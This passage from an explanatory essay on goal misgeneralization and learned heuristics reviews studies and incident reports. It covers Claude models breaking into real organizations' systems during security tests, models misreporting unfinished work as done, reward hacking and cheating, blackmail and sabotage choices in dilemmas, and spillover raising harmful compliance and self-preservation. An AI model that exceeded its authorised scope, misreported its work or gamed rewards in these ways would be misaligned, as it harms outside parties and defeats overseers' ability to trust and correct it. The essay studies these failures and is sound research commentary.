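On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the agent searched needlessly at a rate of 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it, a rise of 39.2 percentage points. On harder problems the rise was 19.9 points. Two other cues that suggest searching, a "REFERENCE" tag and an instruction to enclose the final answer in answer tags, caused rises of 7.7 to 21.7 points. In agents trained without a cue, the same additions raised searching by at most 1.8 points.

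The agent's accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the source tag and 84.4% without it, so a developer who checked only the final answers would probably have missed the problem.

### Why the agent has to be competent first

Yang and colleagues added cues that suggest code, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems, but these had little effect. They attribute this to a difference in learning. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. But the code cues might also have been weaker, so the researchers swapped the two kinds of cue.

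| Cue suggests | Training questions with the cue | Did the agent improve on them? | Largest rise in needless calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Factual | Yes | 39.2 points (search) |
| Code | Mathematics | No | 5.2 points (Python) |
| Code | Factual | Yes | 3.5 points (search) |
| Search | Mathematics | No | 2.2 points (Python) |

Python calls rose by up to 5.3 points even in agents trained without any cue, so the Python results are not evidence of a shortcut. The effect was large only when the agent had learned to use the tool and the cue's meaning suited the tool. The second condition resembles availability, since a tag that the model already associates with web pages should be easier to connect with searching.

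A short calculation suggests why the first requirement holds. Suppose the agent calls a tool on cued questions with probability $p$, and its average reward is $r_1$ with the call and $r_0$ without it. Its expected reward is $p r_1 + (1-p) r_0$. As training raises the log-odds of a call, the expected reward changes at the rate

$$p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0).$$

If searching raises the success rate by 30 percentage points and $p$ is 0.5, this rate is 0.075. If calling Python makes no difference to success, the rate is zero, and training does not systematically link the cue, or anything else, to calling Python.

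A developer who finds no shortcuts in a weak early model has learned little about whether its successor will have them, because a cue can become attached to a tool only as the model gets better at using that tool. Langosco and colleagues set a similar condition, that an agent needs robust skills before its goal can misgeneralize.

The evidence for this is still weak. Yang and colleagues used one model and one random seed per run, and search was the only tool the agent learned to use well. Search and Python differ in many other ways. A better test would be to keep training until the agent benefits from Python, then check whether the code cues begin to work.

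The researchers also varied how often the answer-tag cue appeared on factual questions rather than mathematics problems. When 80% of the cued questions were factual, the cue still raised searching on the harder problems by 11.7 points. At 70%, the effect disappeared. Exceptions in 2% of the levels had made a large difference in CoinRun, so it is surprising that 20% weren't enough here. The short training may explain this, because thirty steps of 64 questions amount to about two passes through the data, and the right rule can take much longer to overtake a shortcut.

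The reward also contributed to the problem, since a correct answer earned 1 however many needless searches came before it. But the reward was the same with and without the tag, so the agent searched more when the tag was present because of the learned cue. When Yang and colleagues then subtracted 0.5 for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary, the cues raised searching by at most 0.3 points.

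### When the right answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions and always made option A the right answer. The reward was correct on every training example. They trained control models on the same questions with the options shuffled. They tested ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

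After the control training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered about 67% of the questions correctly and chose A 33% of the time. After training in which the correct answer was always A, it answered 26% correctly and chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy also fell, from 82% to 31%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly continued to solve the problems, although always choosing A would have earned them full reward. Size alone therefore doesn't determine which models learn this shortcut.

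Many of the models that chose A could still do the mathematics. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. A language model judged that Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning supported the right answer but its choice was wrong in 66% of test questions, compared with 6% for the control. A stricter check, which only compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, found rates of 19% and zero. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both checks show that the model had not simply forgotten how to solve the problems.

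The order of training may have encouraged the shortcut. The models first produced only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and reasoned before answering only in the last stage. In the first two stages, they therefore had to choose an answer in a single pass through the network, which may be too shallow for some of these problems. If so, "choose A" was the only rule they could learn that earned full reward, and because it already did, training in the last stage put little pressure on them to change. Mishra and colleagues did not test this, but they could by having models reason before answering in every stage.

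The habit also carried over to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% for the control. When asked to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, the model chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and in none when it was option B. This is only one question, but swapping the options shows that the model had learned to prefer a position rather than to prefer killing.

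Another 200 training steps with shuffled options restored some models but not others. Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing 70% of the time when killing was option A. That would make sense if the shortcut remains alongside the better rule, as it does in Qiu and colleagues' networks.

### How training one trait changes others

In all these experiments, a cue in the prompt triggers the wrong behaviour, but training can also change how a model behaves without any cue. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, using 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, appetite for risk and claiming to be sentient. They used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version from before it became an assistant, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

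They strengthened one trait at a time by four methods: a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example responses, and reinforcement learning with the trait's score as the reward. Only Qwen3.5-9B received all four. A language model then scored each altered model on every trait. If $z_B$ is the standardized score for trait $B$, the spillover from strengthening trait $A$ is

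$$S(A \to B) = z_B(\text{model after strengthening } A) - z_B(\text{original model}).$$

The other traits typically changed, on average, about a quarter as much as the trait being trained. Some of the effects were unwelcome. Fine-tuning models for cooperation raised their willingness to comply with harmful requests by 0.84 on the standardized scale, and fine-tuning them to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10.

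Hunter and colleagues then compared ways to forecast the spillover from fine-tuning. The table shows the rank correlation between each forecast and the measured spillover, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
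| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data aimed at no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of $B$ on $A$ | 0.18 |

The best forecast requires training other models first, and its score may overstate its accuracy because all three models trained on the same example responses. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that such text never expresses just one trait. If the cooperative examples also happened to sound compliant, all three models could have learned to sound compliant too.

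The average effect of other fine-tuning runs predicts the effect of a given run surprisingly well, even though it ignores which trait was trained. In Qwen3.5-9B, this average change had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the assistant and its base version. Some of what looks like one trait affecting another may therefore be fine-tuning undoing earlier post-training.

Spillover is broader than reliance on a cue because it need not depend on any feature of the prompt, so there may be no tag to remove or options to swap. Models with many different characters could give the same fifty cooperative answers. This ambiguity resembles that of the red doors, but it concerns what else the model will do rather than which feature it responds to.

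A learned heuristic could still cause some cases of misalignment. For instance, a model trained on examples of cooperation might learn to do whatever the other party wants. Adding training examples in which the cooperative act is to refuse would test this. If the model then complied with fewer harmful requests while cooperation stayed high, that heuristic was probably the cause.

### Flawed reward as a rival explanation

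A model can also misbehave because training rewarded the misbehaviour. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 leaving difficult tasks unfinished while reporting success, playing down problems and sometimes cheating. The post attributes this mainly to "poor RL incentives" on tasks that are hard to check. If a grader gives high marks to work that only looks complete, a model that learns to make its work look complete is following its training objective, so the failure is outer misalignment, as it was for the agent that collected full reward for walking into a closet.

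The evidence comes from one researcher's heavy use of the models, often on unusually hard tasks, and the reward data aren't public. Still, it shows that some failures weren't due to inability, because the model typically admitted at once, when asked directly, that it hadn't completed the instructions.

Redwood Research attributes the behaviour largely to a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training, but acknowledges that poor generalization may contribute alongside flawed reward. For instance, Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Redwood suggests that running out may have meant failing the task on some training software. If so, stopping early was sensible in training but became a bad heuristic once newer software could condense the conversation and let the model continue.

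Anthropic could test whether overselling comes from flawed reward or a learned heuristic by checking the scores it received in training. High scores would suggest flawed reward, while low scores, together with overselling on other kinds of task, would suggest a learned heuristic. Anthropic could also correct the graders and retrain. Redwood Research is unsure how much of the problem would remain, but any that remained on new tasks would be better evidence for a heuristic than anything in the post. For early stopping, a tester could keep the task the same and change only the model's estimate of how much context it has left.

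### Break-ins during security tests

The most serious recent case is harder to classify. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during security exercises. It later found a fourth incident. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

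Anthropic first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. In September, it withdrew that judgement and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly put the task ahead of possible harm.

A learned heuristic could explain why Mythos 5 discounted evidence that it was acting on real systems. The rule "everything in an exercise is simulated" works whenever the exercise is properly isolated, and the misconfiguration was a distribution shift that made the rule false. The model was able to recognize the evidence. When Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning in which it clearly said the systems were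 real.

However, Mythos 5's belief that the internet was simulated doesn't seem to have controlled its actions. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, with added evidence that the environment was real. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

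The effect of reminders about which systems were in scope also depended on timing. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This looks like a tendency to continue whatever it had started. The tendency might be a heuristic that usually works in exercises, or it might come from rewards that never penalized the model for succeeding recklessly. Anthropic found no single root cause in the training data. Examples of biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against the rewards having directly taught it.

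To test the heuristic explanation, Anthropic could rerun the incident without the claim that there was no internet access, changing nothing else. A large drop in attacks would suggest that the claim was the cue. The company could then train a model on exercises where the claim is sometimes false and the right response is to stop. If that model kept its hacking skill but left real systems alone, this would show that the earlier training data had taught the wrong rule. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a possible comparison with a British government test that deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, in which the model also took unauthorized actions. If the prompt in that test never called the environment simulated, the model didn't need the false claim to misbehave.

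The lack of an acceptable way to stop may also have mattered. Another of the models, an internal research system, began attacking outsiders after its assigned target shut down. When Anthropic reran it from the point of the shutdown and gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it quit within four turns every time.

The Claude Opus 4.7 incident looks more like reliance on cues. The model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's system and the company's name matched the fictional target's. In a properly isolated exercise, a reachable system with a matching name would normally be the intended target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Changing only the company's name would show how much the match had mattered.

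## Detecting heuristics before deployment and training them away

A distinguishing test uses cases where the intended rule and a suspected heuristic lead to different actions. Rerunning the Opus 4.7 incident with a different company name would be one such test. For the maze agent, the simplest case is a blue door beside a red vase.

An ordinary held-out test can't distinguish an agent that seeks doors from one that follows colour, because its mazes come from the same population as the training mazes. If every door in that population is red, both agents score 100%, however many mazes the test contains. Even if door and colour disagree in one maze in a thousand, the agent that follows colour still scores 99.9% on average, and a test of 1,000 mazes has a 37% chance of containing no such maze. Twenty mazes that each contain a blue door and a red vase would be more informative, because an agent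 choosing between the two objects at random would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the door in all twenty.

### Heuristics nobody thought of

The tester has to suspect colour before building those twenty mazes. Suppose the training doors were also taller than everything else, and nobody noticed. The blue doors in the test are still tall, so an agent that heads for the tallest object passes. The tester can check several suspected features at once by giving them all to the vase, but the door keeps any feature the tester didn't suspect.

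A test can also miss a behaviour because it leaves out the cue that triggers it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, this model did no worse than the regular one. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things when they added a prompt saying that its work would be graded and made a grader visible.

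A language model can help identify more heuristics that an agent might have learned. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the cheese maze and samples from 300 runs of a partly trained agent, then asked how the training might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, the response noted that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. The maze was already a published example of goal misgeneralization, so GPT-4 Turbo's training data may have included it. The responses also identified other possible flaws, which the researchers didn't pursue.

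To correct the agent, they then had GPT-4 Turbo compare pairs of runs from mazes with the cheese in random places. They used its preferences as a new reward for the last third of training, which still took place in the original mazes. The agent did better on fully random mazes for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training, and about the same for three others. The gain was largest for size 4. The method made no difference for size 1 because the cheese never left the corner during training, so a reward for finding cheese and a reward for reaching the corner still favoured the same moves.

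For language models, an automated search such as SURF can find unexpected triggers for a failure, but someone must first describe that failure. Reading a model's written reasoning can also reveal a heuristic, though this method may be getting less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved toward methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

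### Choosing a remedy for the cause

Once a test has exposed a wrong rule, the remedy depends on why the model learned it. More capacity helps when the network couldn't represent the right rule, and more computation, such as a written chain of thought, helps when it couldn't carry out enough steps. Disagreement-based regression is meant for the same kind of limit but has no practical implementation yet. None of these would have stopped CoinRun's agents from running to the far wall, because running right earned full reward during training regardless of the network's size.

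When the network could represent the right rule but learned an easier one, the training data has to include cases where the easier rule does worse. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels provided such cases. Reweighting can make existing exceptions count for more, but it can't help if the data contains none, as when every door is red.

Group-robust training is a form of reweighting that adjusts itself. The developer sorts the training examples into groups, and training minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

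$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y) \mid g\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $g$ is a group. In the modified mazes, each with one red and one blue object, the door is red nine times out of ten. "Go to red" fails in 10% of mazes overall but in all the mazes with a blue door, so group-robust training rejects it. A network that detects shape can reach zero error in both groups by going to the door. A network that detects only colour cannot, and the best it can do is choose at random, which fails half the time in each group. The method therefore spreads a limited network's errors more evenly without curing the limit.

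In practice, it also requires someone to label the groups. To keep a classifier from failing on the blond men in the celebrity photographs, a developer needs to know each person's sex as well as their hair colour, although the task concerns only hair. In a language model's training data, nobody would have thought to label questions of the form "When did X invent Y?"

One workaround is to train a first network in the ordinary way, then train a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. If the first network relied on a shortcut, its errors will mostly be examples where the shortcut fails. But they will also include mislabelled examples, and a network large enough to memorize its training data may make no errors on it. Memorization also weakens group-robust training. A network that fits every example has almost no loss in any group, so training puts little extra emphasis on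 the worst group unless the developer stops early or penalizes large weights.

### Regret and rare levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a method that doesn't need group labels. In effect, the method treats every level as its own group and uses an adversary to find the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible performance.

Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, which in this setting means one particular maze and not a set of network weights. The regret is

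$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward that the policy gets. If reaching the cheese is worth 1 and the agent goes to an empty corner instead, its regret is 1. If walls block every route to the cheese, no policy can score, so the regret is 0. This is why the adversary maximizes regret instead of simply minimizing reward. An adversary looking for low reward could fill the training set with blocked mazes, which give the agent nothing to learn.

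The analysis compares the true goal with a proxy, such as reaching the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a true reward more than $C$ below the maximum. The share of distinguishing levels is $\alpha$ in training and rises to $\beta$ in deployment. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

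Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, so the theorems concern policies within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The first theorem covers ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over the training levels. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, it shows that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and earns a true reward there more than $\beta C$ below the best possible.

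A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. In the cheese maze, with $\alpha$ at 1% and $\beta$ at 90%, an agent that always goes to the corner can lose as little as 1% of its reward in training and 90% in deployment. The theorem shows only that ordinary training could produce such a policy. Whether it does depends on inductive biases, which the theorem does not cover.

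The second theorem covers minimax-regret training. The adversary chooses the distribution of levels $\Lambda$ that gives the policy the most regret, and training looks for the policy that minimizes this worst case:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_\Lambda \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big].$$

The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole level, so a single policy can act optimally in every level and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. Neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ appears in the guarantee. If the agent sees only part of the level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee loosens to allow for it. An imperfect adversary also weakens the guarantee, in proportion to how far it falls short.

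The theorem assumes that the agent can choose from all possible policies, which a real network can't. If a network detects only colour, the adversary can always find a maze that the network fails, and training ends in a compromise like the random choice between red and blue. Minimax-regret training is a remedy for heuristics that are easier to learn than the right rule, but only if the network can learn that rule.

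### What happened in the grid worlds

The researchers tested the idea in three small grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish. The third is a version of keys and chests, where levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, but distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied $\alpha$ from one level in 100,000 to one in ten, also tried the extremes of 0 and 1, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

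Ordinary training sampled levels at random. The regret-based methods kept a stock of levels on which the agent had high regret and trained on those. The simpler method, PLR, drew candidate levels from the ordinary training distribution and kept those with the highest estimated regret. A more flexible method, ACCEL, also made random edits to the levels in its stock.

This amplifies rare levels. Suppose PLR draws 1,000 mazes, 10 of which have the cheese outside the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in those 10 and 0 in the rest. If the stock holds 40 mazes, all 10 get in, and the share of distinguishing mazes in training rises from 1% to 25%. PLR needs only a reward for the cheese and an estimate of the achievable reward, so nobody has to identify the corner as the proxy beforehand.

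With ordinary training, the agents misgeneralized in the corner maze and in keys and chests until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. So the 2% that worked in CoinRun isn't a safe rule of thumb. All the regret-based methods were robust in the corner maze at 1%. The best combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of the highest possible reward, remained robust in all three worlds when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

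Other combinations failed at low values of $\alpha$ because an adversary can amplify only the levels it encounters. PLR cannot help when $\alpha$ is 0. ACCEL could not help either in the main experiments, where its edits never turned one kind of level into the other. In a separate test where edits could create distinguishing levels, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even at $\alpha = 0$.

Estimating regret was harder. The exact calculation solves every maze with a graph algorithm, which isn't possible for most real tasks. The practical estimate is the highest reward the agent has ever achieved in a level minus the reward it achieves there now. An agent that has never done well in a level therefore appears to have little regret there, even if it could do much better. In keys and chests, high rewards rarely happen by chance when there are few chests, so the adversary failed to select the levels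 that mattered. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in this environment, and its flexibility seems to have made the effect of the bad estimates worse.

Outside such worlds, the method is limited because it assumes that the developer can train in the distinguishing situations, which may require a good simulator, and that the reward is correct in those situations. The paper acknowledges that reward functions are often wrong in unusual cases. An adversary that concentrates training on those cases would then teach the agent the faulty reward more thoroughly.

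### Asking a mentor

If developers have no situation before deployment that distinguishes the heuristic from the intended goal, the agent could instead stop and ask for help when it meets one. This leaves the heuristic in place and is meant to limit the damage, however the heuristic arose.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let an agent ask for help in CoinRun. They trained the agent with the coin always at the far right, then ran it in 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. When the agent asked for help, a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, chose its next move. The researchers compared methods for deciding when to ask by how often the first agent reached the coin for a given number of requests.

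In the first tests, the agent asked for help whenever it seemed uncertain about its next move, as judged by one of five measures, such as a low probability for its preferred action. All five did better than no help, and about equally well. But the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after passing the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. This is what we would expect from the mechanism, since an agent that runs right has no reason to be uncertain when a coin appears halfway.

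A separate detector that looked for unusual observations did better, especially when it received the agent's internal state instead of the raw image. Asking the mentor for help at random moments also clearly beat the five measures of uncertainty and did about as well as the detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because the random requests came early in the level, when the mentor could still steer the agent to the coin.

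To set an upper benchmark, they trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask, which would be impossible in a real deployment. Both far outperformed every other method. The helper given the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The helper given only the agent's internal state asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

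Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, which may be too strong. The second helper could have relied on ledges because they were an easier cue than a faint trace of the coin, which would make it another case of a learned heuristic. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents responded a little to the coin, and the maze agent's network tracked its cheese. Still, training puts little pressure on an agent to keep information that never affected its reward, so a warning system built on the agent's internal state could miss exactly the feature that has changed.

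### Training language models on reasons

Language model developers can't list every situation a model will face, so they depend on good behavior carrying over from the situations they train on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* with three fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

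The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 generated transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant never takes the unethical option, but this had surprisingly little effect. They then produced new responses that reach the same decision but also discuss its ethics. Finally, they wrote a quite different dataset in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Training data | Size | Unethical choices |
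|---|---|---|
| None of these datasets | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well on the test as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, with a 28th of the text. It did so even though the advice data contained only conversations and the test required the model to act on its own with tools. The advice data also gave the best overall result on an automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test reduced measured misalignment on the test but not on such audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing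 much of it.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released product, on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

A narrow heuristic, such as "Decline the tempting option in stories like this one", would explain the pattern. That rule fits every transcript of a similar dilemma but is of little use for advising a user, and a model that learned it would pass the test and fail elsewhere. However, Kutasov and colleagues didn't look for such a rule inside the model. The two datasets also differ in more than how closely they resemble the test, because Claude rewrote each piece of advice to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the rate of unethical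 choices was 19%, so the quality of the responses accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and a setting unlike the test's is evidently not enough by itself.

Some of their other results look more directly like reliance on a cue. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Nearly all of the harmlessness training for Claude 4 had consisted of chats without tools, so a rule like "behave well in a chat" would have been enough to fit it. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to the same chats, though the tools were never useful, and varied the instructions at the start, behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster during training. They think the original failure occurred where safety training had left a gap, and the model fell back on what it had read about AIs, including science fiction in which they misbehave.

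They tested that interpretation by training models on invented documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in models that otherwise had only generic chat training, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of such documents persisted after later reinforcement learning.

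Breadth seems to matter for small models too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. A method's overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the possible improvement it achieved on each benchmark, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored 0 overall, however well it did on the others. For every failure, the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

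### How far good conduct carries over

People at the same company differ in emphasis about how well this works. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt, with its drop from 22% to 15%, is an example. Their later successes don't contradict Lindsey, who wrote only that this happens often.

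The evidence from later models is more troubling. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has applied its improved methods to every production model since Opus 4.5. That should include Opus 4.7, which still attacked a real company during a security exercise. The researchers had warned that these methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

OpenAI reported a more encouraging result from mixing a small share of realistic conversations into ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training only on health conversations also improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).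 Training without any health or science data improved scores on the health benchmarks.

Those substantial transfers between subjects don't contradict Lindsey, because scores on most of 53 benchmarks can rise while the model still behaves badly in some narrow setting that none of them tests.

### When consistency preserves the wrong rule

If an irrelevant cue changes a model's behavior, one option is to train the model to behave the same way with and without the cue. This is one kind of consistency training, which rewards a model for giving consistent answers across related prompts or repeated attempts. It usually doesn't need correct answers from people, which saves labeling work but also means that the training adds no information about which rule is right.

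Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods on open models that they had trained to misbehave. To make models sycophantic, they trained them on problems in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and is always right. A model could answer all of these correctly either by checking the arithmetic or by confirming the user's answer. In the test, the users were wrong, and the models often still confirmed their answers.

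Five of the methods produce new training examples from the model's own answers, such as by keeping the answer it is most confident in or asking it to revise a draft. Only 25% of 174 runs with these methods reduced sycophancy, compared with about half expected from a method with no systematic effect. Another method trains the model's internal activity to be the same whether or not the prompt includes the user's claim, and raised sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points. Africa and Mani explain that their models were often sycophantic even on the prompts meant to be clean, so the training copied the sycophancy from those prompts to the others.

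The damage occurred only in some cases. The activity-matching method lowered reward hacking by 55.2 points. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in a base version of Llama 3.1 but left it almost unchanged in the versions already trained as assistants. The researchers also planted an explicit shortcut in restaurant reviews by linking mentions of ambience to high ratings in training and reversing the relationship in the test. The five answer-based methods had no systematic effect on this shortcut, and half of the runs improved.

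Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses erratic behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. The proposal fits those two results but doesn't obviously explain the restaurant-review result, since a model that relies on mentions of ambience should do so fairly steadily. In a control experiment, training models on their own unselected answers left sycophancy roughly unchanged, while training them on answers they had revised raised it by 7.8 points, so the selecting and revising appear to cause the increase.

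They recommend removing sycophancy before any consistency training and testing for it again afterwards. Problems in which the user is wrong would be useful for both the removal and the testing.
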